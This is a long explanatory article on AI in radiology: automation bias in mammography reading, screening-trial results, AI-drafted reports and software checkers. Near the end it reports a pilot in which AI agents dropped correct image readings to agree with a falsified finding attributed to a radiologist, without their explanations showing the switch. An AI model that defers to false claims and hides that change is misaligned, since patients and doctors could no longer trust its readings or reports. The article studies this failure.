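In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when software misses a disease. Ten readers from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they reread the mammograms using a commercial program made by Lunit. The program scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marked those that scored 10 or more.

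The researchers chose a test set with many of the software's mistakes. The software had correctly marked 26 of the cancers and missed another 14. It had put false prompts on the mammograms of 14 healthy women and none on those of another six. Biopsy results or three years of follow-up showed which women had cancer.

A typical reader found ten of the 14 missed cancers without AI (median sensitivity 71%) but only five or six with it (39%). These readers were experienced screeners, and the qualified radiologists in Munich had dismissed false marks. Experience seems to protect radiologists better against a wrong mark, which they can inspect, than against a missing one.

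The eye-tracking data offer a partial explanation. On the missed cancers, the readers' eyes fixed on a spot 0.44 times per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that reduced search effort led to undetected lesions. But the readers made only about one fewer fixation over a 30-second reading, while they lost nearly half of their detections. They probably also looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the software had not marked them.

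A narrower search isn't always harmful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Jessie Gommers and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI, the radiologists were better at telling cancers from healthy breasts, although they looked at less of each breast. The researchers found no evidence of a difference in mean sensitivity or specificity, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The Dutch test set was not built around the software's mistakes, so looking at the areas the software marked was usually a good strategy.

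In Taib and colleagues' study, readers' median specificity rose from 21% to 39% when the software falsely marked a healthy breast. This result is harder to explain, because one would expect false marks to make readers recall more healthy women for further tests.

One reason is that these mammograms were difficult to read. Without AI, the typical reader had a specificity of 21%, which means recalling 11 of the 14 healthy women. Another reason is that the software shows prompts even for spots with low scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whose mammogram had three prompts, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked it for recall without AI, but only two did so with AI. The study counted these prompts as false positives, but a reader who already suspects a spot may well be reassured to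 see that the software gave it only 35 out of 100.

On this account, both results have the same cause. A low score on a healthy breast and a missing prompt on a cancer both persuade readers not to recall the woman, which helps in the first case and harms in the second. According to Hall, the researchers think that readers also reviewed the false prompts more quickly and superficially. The average fixation on those cases shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. (AuntMinnie assigns the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, but Taib and colleagues' abstract assigns them to the false prompts.)

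The readers always worked without AI first, so the order of the rounds could also explain the result. If they had become less willing to recall women by the second round, sensitivity would have fallen and specificity would have risen, as they did. However, the readers' eye movements changed only on cases where the software was wrong, which counts against this explanation. Ten readers and one program are too few to settle the question, and the readers had little experience of reading with AI. Sánchez classifies the result as a signal, his term for a finding from a single study or a weak design.

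Taib and colleagues want makers to reduce missed cancers without adding prompts, because the median reading took 25 seconds with no prompts and 34 seconds with four or more. This is hard to do by adjusting the software's threshold. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, pooled results for another program, Transpara, on real screening mammograms at different thresholds. At a threshold of 9, Transpara missed a cancer in 0.12% of examinations and gave a false positive in about 11%. At a threshold of 3, misses fell to 0.02%, but false positives rose to about 72%.

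### How many diseases the pair misses

The experiments measure how radiologists perform when the AI is wrong. The number of patients whose disease is missed also depends on how often the AI is wrong and how often radiologists reject its correct results.

Let s be the software's sensitivity, a the share of its correct flags that the radiologist accepts, and c the share of its misses that the radiologist catches. The radiologist and the software together then miss this share of the diseased patients:

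s(1 − a) + (1 − s)(1 − c)

The first term covers diseases that the software flagged and the radiologist dismissed. The second covers diseases that neither of them found.

Suppose that 50 patients have a disease and the software has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 45 of them and misses 5. If the radiologist accepts 97% of the correct flags and catches 55% of the software's misses, 1.35 patients are missed because the radiologist rejects a correct flag and 2.25 because neither the software nor the radiologist finds the disease, for a total of 3.6. A radiologist with 85% sensitivity working alone would miss 7.5. The software therefore cuts the number of missed cases by about half, and most of the remaining ones are cases the software missed. All of these numbers are invented, and the table changes them one at a time.

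| | Correct flags rejected | AI misses not caught | Total missed of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1.35 | 2.25 | 3.6 |
| Radiologist catches none of the AI's misses | 1.35 | 5.0 | 6.35 |
| Radiologist accepts only 85% of correct flags | 6.75 | 2.25 | 9.0 |
| Software has a sensitivity of only 70% | 1.05 | 6.75 | 7.8 |
| Radiologist alone, 85% sensitivity | – | – | 7.5 |

In this example, even a radiologist who never caught one of the software's misses would do better with it than alone. Distrusting the software does more harm than overlooking its misses, because it makes nine times as many correct flags as misses. The teleradiology survey suggests that distrust is also common.

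A Singapore experiment also suggests that radiologists benefit much less from AI software than they could. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists read 500 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The software alone distinguished cancers from healthy breasts better than the trainees did. But with its help, the share of cancers detected rose only from 56.9% to 61.6% for junior trainees and from 55.4% to 64.1% for senior trainees. The consultants' increase, from 68.5% to 70.5%, was small enough that it could be due to chance.

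A lower total of missed cases can also hide harm to particular patients. Suppose the radiologist in the example catches 71% of the software's misses when working alone but 39% when working with it, like the screeners in the eye-tracking experiment. Of the five patients whose disease the software misses, the radiologist would miss 1.45 alone and 3.05 with AI. Among the other 45, the radiologist's misses would fall from 6.05 alone to 1.35 with AI. The total would still fall from 7.5 to 4.4, but the radiologist would miss between one and two patients whom they would have diagnosed without the software.

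### Results from screening programmes

In a screening programme, researchers can measure the total directly. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists looked at each mammogram first without the software's marks, then with any it had made.

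Sánchez reports that in the full trial, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 per 1,000 in the group without it, where every woman had two human readers. The radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

Researchers also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round is due, because finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that fewer were missed. Some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

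The trial was designed to show that the interval-cancer rate with AI was no more than 20% higher than without it. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly met its goal, but it didn't prove that AI prevents interval cancers. The gain in sensitivity is stronger evidence because it was statistically significant. An overall rate can't separate cancers the software left unmarked from those it marked and the radiologists dismissed, so the trial gives no value for either term of the formula.

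There are limits to how widely the result applies. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports that the programme used one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and that most of the radiologists were experienced. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis of work published up to 2025, found that this was the only randomised trial to have shown higher cancer detection. (It describes interval-cancer results as still to come in every trial, which the January publication has overtaken.)

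Other programmes have reported similar gains without randomisation. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, cites increases in detection of 17% and 18%, though these could also reflect differences between the women screened. A British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is now testing whether software can replace the second human reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

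The trial results and the laboratory results are compatible. The software had missed a cancer on 14 of the 60 mammograms in the eye-tracking experiment. At the systematic review's rate of 0.12%, a radiologist in a screening programme would see such a case about once in 830 mammograms. Even if automation bias roughly doubled the misses on those cases, the software's correct marks on other women's mammograms could help radiologists find more cancers than the bias made them miss.

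But radiologists may catch a smaller share of AI errors in daily practice than in the laboratory. Radiologists who notice that the software is wrong on one scan in four have good reason to become suspicious of it, but they may trust it more if they rarely see it fail. Readers are also more likely to miss a disease the less common it is, according to Dr. Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). About 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have breast cancer, compared with two-thirds of the women in the eye-tracking experiment. None of these studies measured how often radiologists in daily screening catch cancers that the AI missed, so the rate could be above or below 39%.

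### Reading first, confidence scores and training

One safeguard is to have radiologists reach their own conclusion before they see the AI result, as the Royal College of Radiologists' draft requires for trainees. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the Milan breast radiologist Pesapane calls this the "cheapest available protection" against anchoring, though his own experiment gives it little support.

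AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes that experiment, which European Radiology published in 2026. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the software's suggested grades up or down by one category. When the radiologists saw the altered grade before making a decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they saw it after an initial reading, they were misled almost as often, changing a correct answer to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

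This may not be true of every kind of error. A shift of one grade is a matter of judgment, and a radiologist can easily persuade themselves to accept it. A missed cancer is partly a problem of searching, and if a radiologist has searched the whole breast before seeing the AI result, an absence of AI marks can't lead them to cut that search short. The MASAI radiologists worked in this order and the trial went well, but it can't show whether the order helped, because every radiologist in the AI group used it. A direct test would repeat the eye-tracking experiment with some readers seeing the prompts from the start and others only after their own reading.

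Reading the scan before seeing the AI's marks also takes time. The nine radiologists in Munich looked at the marks first and averaged 136 seconds per scan with AI, compared with 179 without it. A full search before the marks appear would probably use up much of that saving.

A more radical proposal is to give the software and the radiologist separate tasks. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises an editorial by Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, who argue that radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves. In one of their proposed arrangements, the radiologist interprets the scan and the software then helps with the report. In another, the software handles some cases alone. Both spare the radiologist from having to weigh the software's reading against their own, but if the software clears a scan by itself, no radiologist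 catches what it missed.

Software can also display how confident it is, one of the safeguards Dratsch and colleagues suggested, according to Imaging Technology News. The low scores in the eye-tracking example may have helped the readers dismiss false prompts. But a score can't help with a cancer that scores below the display threshold. Pesapane warns that a score of 87 doesn't mean an 87% chance of cancer. The Lausanne aneurysm model's probabilities had the same problem.

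The Milan team also tried heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the software. With these, the radiologists followed the altered grades about half as often, in 17.8% of readings when the AI result came first and 17.2% when it came second. This is the largest improvement in any of the experiments, but it may overstate how much heatmaps help. The radiologists always read with heatmaps last, when they had already seen the mammograms twice. The researchers had also altered only the grade, so the heatmap presumably still reflected the software's original analysis and could have exposed the change. When software makes a real mistake, the grade and the heatmap come from the same faulty analysis. Pesapane himself writes that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment feel more convincing.

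The evidence that training helps is even weaker. Sánchez cites a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Wrong advice from a chatbot still impaired their reasoning. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. Years of practice offer some protection, but not enough. The most experienced radiologists in Milan followed 30.0% of the altered grades that they saw first, compared with 41.7% for the least experienced.

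Pesapane also proposes that radiologists write one line whenever they reject the software's reading or drop their own in favor of it. He argues that after a year, a department could see from these notes where its tool fails. The log would still omit cancers that both the radiologist and the software missed.

### Losing the skill to read without AI

Radiologists can catch the software's misses only if they can find disease without it. If routine use of AI weakens that ability, they will catch a smaller share of its misses over time, and short experiments won't show the decline.

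The only direct evidence that Sánchez's review found comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out adenomas on the video. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

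The drop is large for doctors with that much experience, but AI may not have caused it. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the centres may have begun to use AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found the drop, but the study covered only three months on each side, so the change could be seasonal or temporary. Even if the loss is real, the doctors may have become less attentive without the software rather than less skilled, and attention might recover faster than skill.

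It is also uncertain how far the finding applies to radiology, because a colonoscopist has to steer the camera while watching a moving picture, and a radiologist can go back over a still image. But both have to notice small things that nobody has pointed out, and radiologists in the eye-tracking experiment became worse at this as soon as the software was on the screen.

Trainees may face a greater risk, because they could come to rely on the software before they have learned to read without it. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser calls for particular care in preparing them. The trainees in Munich found all the aneurysms with AI and only 69% without it. If they had used the software every day, their supervisors might not have noticed how many aneurysms they would miss without it.

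Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly test how well doctors perform without AI, though he notes that nobody has yet shown that this improves safety. The tests would need scans with known diagnoses, including some of the software's errors, because a radiologist's score on the scans the software gets wrong is the best measure of whether their check of each case still works.

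## Checking a report that software has drafted

AI drafts a complete report before the radiologist has interpreted the scan. The radiologist then compares the text with the images, corrects it and signs it, much as a senior radiologist does with a trainee's report.

Editing a draft is a different task from judging a mark, which stands for one claim about one place that the radiologist can go straight to. A draft contains a claim in almost every sentence, often with no indication of where to look, and many of the claims are that something is normal. To confirm the words "no pneumothorax" (no air between the lung and the chest wall), the radiologist has to search the edges of both lungs, as they would on a scan the software had left unmarked. They also have to think of whatever the draft leaves out. *For the record*, a review of voice software for writing up medical consultations, reports that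 omissions may be particularly hard for doctors to find, because there is no wrong sentence to correct.

### How the software writes a report

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. Northwestern University's hospital system in Illinois built one for its own X-rays, described in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025). The software crops and resizes the images and arranges them in a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel square, with the current exam on the right and an earlier one on the left. The first part of the network, the image encoder, divides the square into small patches and turns them into numbers that represent what they show.

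The second part, the text decoder, is a language model. It receives those numbers along with a few lines of text giving the type of exam, the reason for it, the earlier exam and the name of the radiologist, whose style the draft is presumably meant to match. It then writes the report one word or word fragment at a time, choosing each based on the image data, the lines of text and the words already written. A draft takes about three seconds.

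The network learns to do this from past scans and the reports that radiologists wrote about them. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Harrison.ai trained a larger model in three stages. The company first trained a language model on radiology reports. It then trained the image encoder to match images with their reports, using about 6 million examples and wrong matches that were increasingly hard to rule out. Finally, it trained the whole model on conversations about images.

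The difficult wrong matches matter because radiology reports are repetitive, and a model can do well by learning which sentence usually comes next. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) states its finding in its title. If most patients with a cough have a normal heart, software that has barely used the picture can write "normal heart size" and usually be right, but it will be wrong for the patients whose hearts are enlarged.

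Models can also pick up phrases that don't fit the patient. Radiologists often compare a scan with an earlier one, so a model may write a comparison when no earlier scan exists. In RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, Eun Kyoung Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford, gives this as an example of a hallucination, which she defines as a mention of something that was not in the model's input. To guard against this, the Northwestern software enters "None" in the comparison field when it finds no earlier X-ray of the same body part, according to the study's supplement, Huang (2025).

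### A draft with three errors

Suppose a 70-year-old man with a cough has his first chest X-ray, and the software produces this invented draft:

> Findings: Small pleural effusion on the left, larger than on the previous X-ray. No consolidation. No pneumothorax. Normal heart size.
>
> Impression: Enlarging left pleural effusion.

A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, and consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or pus, as in pneumonia. The man does have a small effusion, but it is on the right. He also has a 12 mm nodule, a small round spot that could be cancer, partly hidden behind his left collarbone.

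| Error | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| False statement: the effusion has grown since an earlier X-ray | The list of his earlier exams in the PACS, which is empty |
| Left-right error: the effusion is on the left | The side marker on the image, compared with the word "left" in the draft |
| Omission: the nodule | A full search of both lungs |

Reading the draft carefully would expose none of these errors, because the text is fluent and consistent. The radiologist could find the false comparison without looking at the image. The wrong side is easier to overlook than it sounds, because a radiologist who reads "small pleural effusion" and then sees one has confirmed most of the sentence, and because the patient's left side appears on the right of the screen on a standard chest X-ray. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, a study of AI-written chest X-ray reports, warns that such an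 error can send a doctor to the wrong side of the chest for a procedure such as draining the fluid.

The omitted nodule is the hardest of the three errors to catch. A nodule is not consolidation, so everything in the draft about the lung tissue is true. If the radiologist corrects only the other two errors and signs, the final report will look carefully edited, and the treating doctor will have no reason to suspect a nodule.

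### Reporting times and errors from 2024 to 2026

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which one qualified radiologist and two trainees reported 20 chest CTs. They started either from a draft or from a standard template in which every sentence describes normal anatomy. The researchers used GPT-4, a general language model, to turn the original reports into drafts, so no software had analysed the scans. They also used it to plant one to three errors in half of the drafts.

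The median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with a draft. The signed reports contained an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors with a draft and 0.38 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The time saved varied widely among readers. One reader's median time fell from 678 to 356 seconds and another's only from 904 to 879.

The pilot is weak evidence that people catch planted errors. Only about 15 of the 59 signed reports began as drafts with planted errors, and the main result counts every error in the signed reports, so it doesn't show what share of the planted ones the readers removed. The screen also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether true or false. This would have drawn attention to invented findings but not to omitted ones, because the template's normal wording stayed unhighlighted. Four of the researchers worked part-time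 for a2z Radiology AI, which develops drafting software.

Later studies used drafts that software had written from the images. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* describes one by Hong and colleagues, published in March 2025, in which five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays. The drafts cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds per X-ray, and the radiologists missed fewer cases of certain conditions.

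The Northwestern study examined the software's use in a working hospital system. Between November 2023 and April 2024, radiologists used the software's drafts for 11,980 X-rays, about four-fifths of which were of the chest. Huang and colleagues compared these with the same number of X-rays that the same radiologists had read shortly before they started using the software. The average time per X-ray fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. This saving of 29.4 seconds has a margin of error of 21.5 seconds either way, so the true saving could be much smaller or larger. Radiologists in the same system who didn't have the software showed no change in speed, so a general speed-up is an unlikely explanation.

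The radiologists edited most drafts before signing them. In the typical chest report, they made 31 word changes for every 100 words in the draft, and in reports on other body parts they made 63. Many of these changes may have been stylistic, so the counts don't show how many errors the radiologists corrected.

Colleagues reviewed 800 final reports without knowing which half had been written with software drafts. They found no significant difference between the two groups in clinical accuracy or writing quality, and the groups did not differ in how often reviewers found omissions or extraneous content. This is the best published evidence that software drafts did not make that hospital system's reports noticeably worse.

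The reviewers could still have missed a small increase in errors, since they were unanimous on clinical accuracy for only 61.4% of the reports. Such disagreement is normal. When three radiologists reviewed chest X-ray reports in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), at least two agreed on a correction in only 74 of 369 instances (20.1%) for AI-generated reports and in 14.6% for the original reports.

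Huang and colleagues also counted addenda, the notes that radiologists attach to a signed report to correct it. They found 17 among the reports written with drafts and 16 among the earlier ones. But a radiologist adds such a note only when someone notices the mistake, so these counts are a poor measure of missed disease.

The same study shows how a draft can omit a finding. The researchers searched the drafts' text for unexpected, urgent pneumothoraxes. Radiologists had reported 33 among 97,651 X-rays, and the system flagged 24 of them. In eight of the other nine, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft stated there was no significant one. Only a limited group of radiologists had access to the drafts, so these cases don't show how often someone editing a draft would have caught the omission. The final reports were also the reference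 standard, so a pneumothorax that both the software and the radiologist missed was not counted.

The study was not randomised and covered one hospital system. The radiologists had to select the draft template themselves and may have used it more often for scans that suited it. Huang and colleagues note that they could not compare an edited draft with an independently written report on the same X-ray. They suggest having radiologists read each X-ray twice to allow that comparison.

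A 2026 experiment separates the effect of an AI draft from the effect of its format. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Chest Radiograph Reporting* summarises the study, in which eight trainees and medical students reported 35 bedside chest X-rays, first in free text, then with a structured form, and finally with the form already filled in by AI. The average time fell from 88.1 seconds with free text to 37.3 with the form and 25.0 with the prefilled form. About four-fifths of the saving therefore came from replacing free text with a form, without AI.

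Accuracy improved only with the AI's answers, and the least experienced readers gained most, reaching the level of the others. Everyone completed the three rounds in the same order, two weeks apart, with the same X-rays, so familiarity with the images may have helped in the last round. Six of the eight readers had little trust in the AI, which may have made them check its answers more carefully than they would in daily use. The experiment included no qualified radiologists, and the summary does not give the number of wrong answers the readers left in the form.

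### What the drafts contain before editing

How much radiologists have to correct depends heavily on the model. According to RSNA, Hong compared two agent-based systems, a specialised model for radiology reports and a general-purpose model. The share of acceptable drafts ranged from 28% to 67%, and the hallucination rate from 5% to 55%. She estimates from several published studies that 15–20% of all generated reports contain hallucinations or unsupported statements.

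The rates differ by a factor of eleven, so a hospital can't rely on good results from someone else's model. Even a low rate is a problem, because rare errors, like rare diseases, are easier to miss. If one draft in 20 contains an invention, the radiologist has to stay alert through the 19 that don't. If half the drafts contain an invention, the radiologist will stay alert but may save no time. Hong points out that revising a report can be as burdensome as writing it from scratch.

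The better models come close to radiologists on overall scores. ReachMD reports a study in which chest radiologists rated 88.4% of AI-generated chest X-ray reports as acceptable, compared with 89.2% of reports written by radiologists. The AI reports were more sensitive to abnormalities that needed follow-up but less specific. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes another large chest X-ray study, in which reviewers noted missed abnormalities in 18.5% of their ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports.

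Similar totals can include different mistakes. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* describes a test of six models on 247 chest X-rays. The best model found 27% of the nodules, and the worst found one nodule in 154 cases. The researchers didn't train the models specially for the task or compare them with dedicated nodule software, so the result doesn't apply to every commercial product. But it suggests that a general model can write a plausible report while missing most abnormalities of an important kind, such as nodules like the one in the invented draft.

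### Errors that survive the radiologist's edit

The number of errors in a draft matters to the patient only if some remain in the final report. If a set of drafts contains d errors, the radiologist corrects a share r of them and introduces n new ones, the final reports contain this many:

d(1 − r) + n

A more accurate draft doesn't guarantee a more accurate final report. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 drafts contain 20 errors, and the radiologist corrects 80% of them and adds none, leaving four. If a better model makes only ten errors, but the radiologist has come to trust it and corrects only 60% of them, four errors still remain.

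Some evidence suggests that radiologists revise fewer drafts as they get used to them. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes an experiment by Hong and colleagues with five radiologists and 756 chest X-rays. The share of drafts that the radiologists approved without revision rose during the study. The researchers took this as a sign of growing confidence and called for research on how such confidence affects diagnosis. We can't tell from the approval rate alone whether the radiologists had learned that the drafts were good or had begun to check them less.

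In November 2026, two companies published results from much larger sets of scans. Both sell or plan to sell the software, so their figures remain company claims until outside researchers can examine the data.

Mosaic Clinical Technologies belongs to Radiology Partners, a US company whose network includes more than 4,000 radiologists. Mosaic's AI laboratory, Cognita, used its models to draft reports on 237,905 X-ray and CT exams that radiologists had already reported without AI. Panels of radiologists then reviewed a random selection of the cases in which the draft, the original report or both contained one of 50 conditions. The panels did not know which source had reported the condition. The company claims that the drafts included confirmed findings that the original reports had missed, increasing detection by about 40% on average. It also claims that 91.2% of the chest X-ray drafts were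 free of errors, compared with 83.0% of the original reports.

The design can show that a draft contains findings that radiologists missed, and the blinding makes the comparison fairer. The design can't show how many abnormalities both the drafts and the radiologists missed, because the panels reviewed only cases in which at least one of them had reported something. The detection figure also includes findings the drafts added without subtracting those they left out.

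Above all, these were unedited drafts. At 91.2%, about one chest X-ray draft in 11 still needs a correction. Mosaic measured radiologists' speed when they used drafts in practice and claims a gain of more than 27% for CT and 31% for X-rays, but it gives no figure for the errors that remained after they edited the drafts. It monitors how often radiologists keep or change drafted findings, partly to detect over-reliance, but hasn't published the rates.

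Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a preliminary study by Aidoc, another AI company, of final reports from more than 20,000 cases. Specialist radiologists reviewed the reports without knowing which had begun as drafts from Aidoc's First Read software. They found discrepancies likely to matter clinically in 2.4% of CT reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%.

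These rates include any draft errors that the radiologist failed to correct, so they matter more to patients than the accuracy of unedited drafts. But because they are totals, they can't show how many of the remaining errors came from the software, how many the radiologists would have made anyway, or what share of the draft errors the radiologists caught. The comparison is also fair only if similar radiologists read similar scans with and without First Read. If they used it mainly for easier cases, reports drafted with it would look better even if the software had no effect.

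Harrison.ai also claims in its announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), that unedited drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. The patient benefits only if the radiologist believes the draft, and the teleradiology survey suggests that many radiologists would not.

Researchers could measure r directly by giving radiologists real drafts with known errors, mixed with correct ones at a realistic rate, and checking each signed report for the errors that remained. They have done something similar with medical notes produced by speech recognition. *For the record* cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% before human review to 7.8% afterwards. But those notes were much worse before review than the best radiology drafts, and their reviewers had no scan to interpret, so the result can't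 be used as an estimate of r.

### Approval in the United States and Europe

The FDA has given several drafting tools a breakthrough designation. This gives the company more regular contact with the agency, priority review and, where appropriate, more flexible requirements for clinical trials. It doesn't give the company permission to sell the product. According to Harrison.ai's announcement, 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation.

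Cognita's chest X-ray model received the FDA's breakthrough designation in March 2026, and the company describes it as the first generative AI model in radiology to do so. Aidoc's First Read received the designation in June for detecting and describing four life-threatening findings, as Palmer (2026) reported in the STAT article *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*. When Aidoc (2026) announced the decision, it named automation bias among the known risks of such software. Harrison.ai announced its designation in late November. At that point, none of the three tools had US clearance for drafting reports.

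Palmer reports that radiology practices already use the Cognita and Aidoc tools on patients' scans, in research studies that ethics boards have approved. Mosaic's models had drafted reports for nearly 8 million exams by 22 October 2026 and were adding more than 37,000 a day. At that scale, a drafting tool can influence many treatment decisions long before the FDA has judged its safety and effectiveness.

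In November 2026, a2z Radiology AI announced that its product a2z-Drafter had been certified under the EU's medical device rules in Class IIb, the second-highest risk class. It analyses CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis for 182 findings and produces a structured list, which a hospital's reporting system can turn into draft text. The FDA has not cleared it, and a2z doesn't sell it in the United States.

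The fixed list makes the tool easier to test. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-founder of a2z and one of the researchers behind the 2024 pilot, says each finding had to meet its own criteria, set in advance. A model that writes freely can produce thousands of findings, along with their location, severity and change over time. Cognita's chief executive told Palmer that testing every one would be "infeasible". With a fixed list, however, the radiologist still has to search for anything that isn't on it.

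### Using a second program as the checker

A second program could check every draft without getting tired. The simplest kind reads only the text. RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* describes how Yifan Peng and colleagues at Weill Cornell Medicine trained language models to find four kinds of error: a wrong "no" or "not", confusion of left and right, wrong statements about change over time, and transcription mistakes. The best model's F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alerts that are correct, was 0.780 out of 1.

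The researchers then ran two models on 55,339 real chest reports. Both models flagged the same kind of error in 606 of them. Two radiologists reviewed 200 of the flagged reports. Both found the error in 99, and at least one found it in 163. They reviewed only flagged reports, so the number of errors the models missed is unknown.

Such a program could catch a report that places an effusion on the right in the findings and on the left in the impression. It would probably pass the invented draft, which gives the same wrong side in both parts, and it can't detect a nodule that the text never mentions. Tests of proofreading software can also leave out the most serious errors. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* began with 4,480 corrected reports from a hospital in Wenzhou. It excluded misdiagnoses, disputed reports and errors that could be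 verified only by looking at the images again, which left 1,363 reports, fewer than a third.

A checker therefore needs information from the image. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) tests a language model that compares the report with scores based on the X-ray. The model detected 97.7% of the inconsistencies and correctly passed 99.4% of the consistent items. For a set of fixed rules using the same information, the figures were 85.5% and 75.6%. The researchers caution that these results don't establish how the model would perform on new patients. The model's judgment also can't be better than the scores it uses. If the program that supplies the scores learned from the same kind of X-rays as the drafting software, both may miss the same nodule, and their agreement will make the report look correct.

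A checker may also defer to the text it is supposed to check. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) tested AI agents, which are language models that can call other programs as tools. Each agent answered yes-or-no questions about medical images and then received a false finding that contradicted the correct answer. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5, abandoned its correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the false finding was a sentence attributed to a radiologist, but in only 1 of 13 when the finding came from an image-analysis tool.

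The weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, switched to the conflicting reading in most cases, whatever the source of that reading. The conflict almost never appeared in the agents' explanations. In one case, the strongest model first described the diaphragm as normally curved, then reported that the curve was lost, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist".

This was a pilot with 20 questions, and the agents were answering them rather than checking drafts. The agents also received the attributed sentence in a different way from the tool's result, so the word "radiologist" may not explain the difference. Still, the experiment suggests that a checking program should record its own reading of the image before it receives the draft, and that a radiologist can't rely on the program's explanation to show that its reading changed.

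Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, measured how much a second program reduces errors. Six AI agents wrote documents such as follow-up records and summaries for cancer meetings from invented patient files, many of which contained a misleading statement. Without extra checks, 19.4% of the attempts led to a serious error, such as recording a finding on the wrong side. Fixed rules reduced this to 16.7%, and adding a language model as a checker reduced it to 13.2%. About two-thirds of the actions the checks blocked would have caused no error. The test used only text, so it did not measure how well a checker can compare a draft with a scan.

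Software can also make the radiologist's own check easier. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes that drafting systems show the source of each piece of text, such as a measurement, an earlier report or an AI model, and flag claims that have no support. In the invented draft, such a system would flag "larger than on the previous X-ray" because there is no earlier exam to support it. A link from "effusion on the left" to the fluid on the image would make the wrong side easier to notice. The draft doesn't mention the nodule, so the radiologist would still have to find it by searching the lungs.

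## What treating doctors receive and how they use it

An error left in a signed radiology report looks the same as the correct sentences around it. The treating doctor has to make decisions from that text, usually without knowing whether software marked the images, took measurements or wrote the first draft.

### From a score to a line in the record

Suppose the software does mark the 3 mm aneurysm of the hypothetical woman with dizziness. The table shows how that result passes from the software to her family doctor's files. The scores and wording are invented.

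| Stage | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
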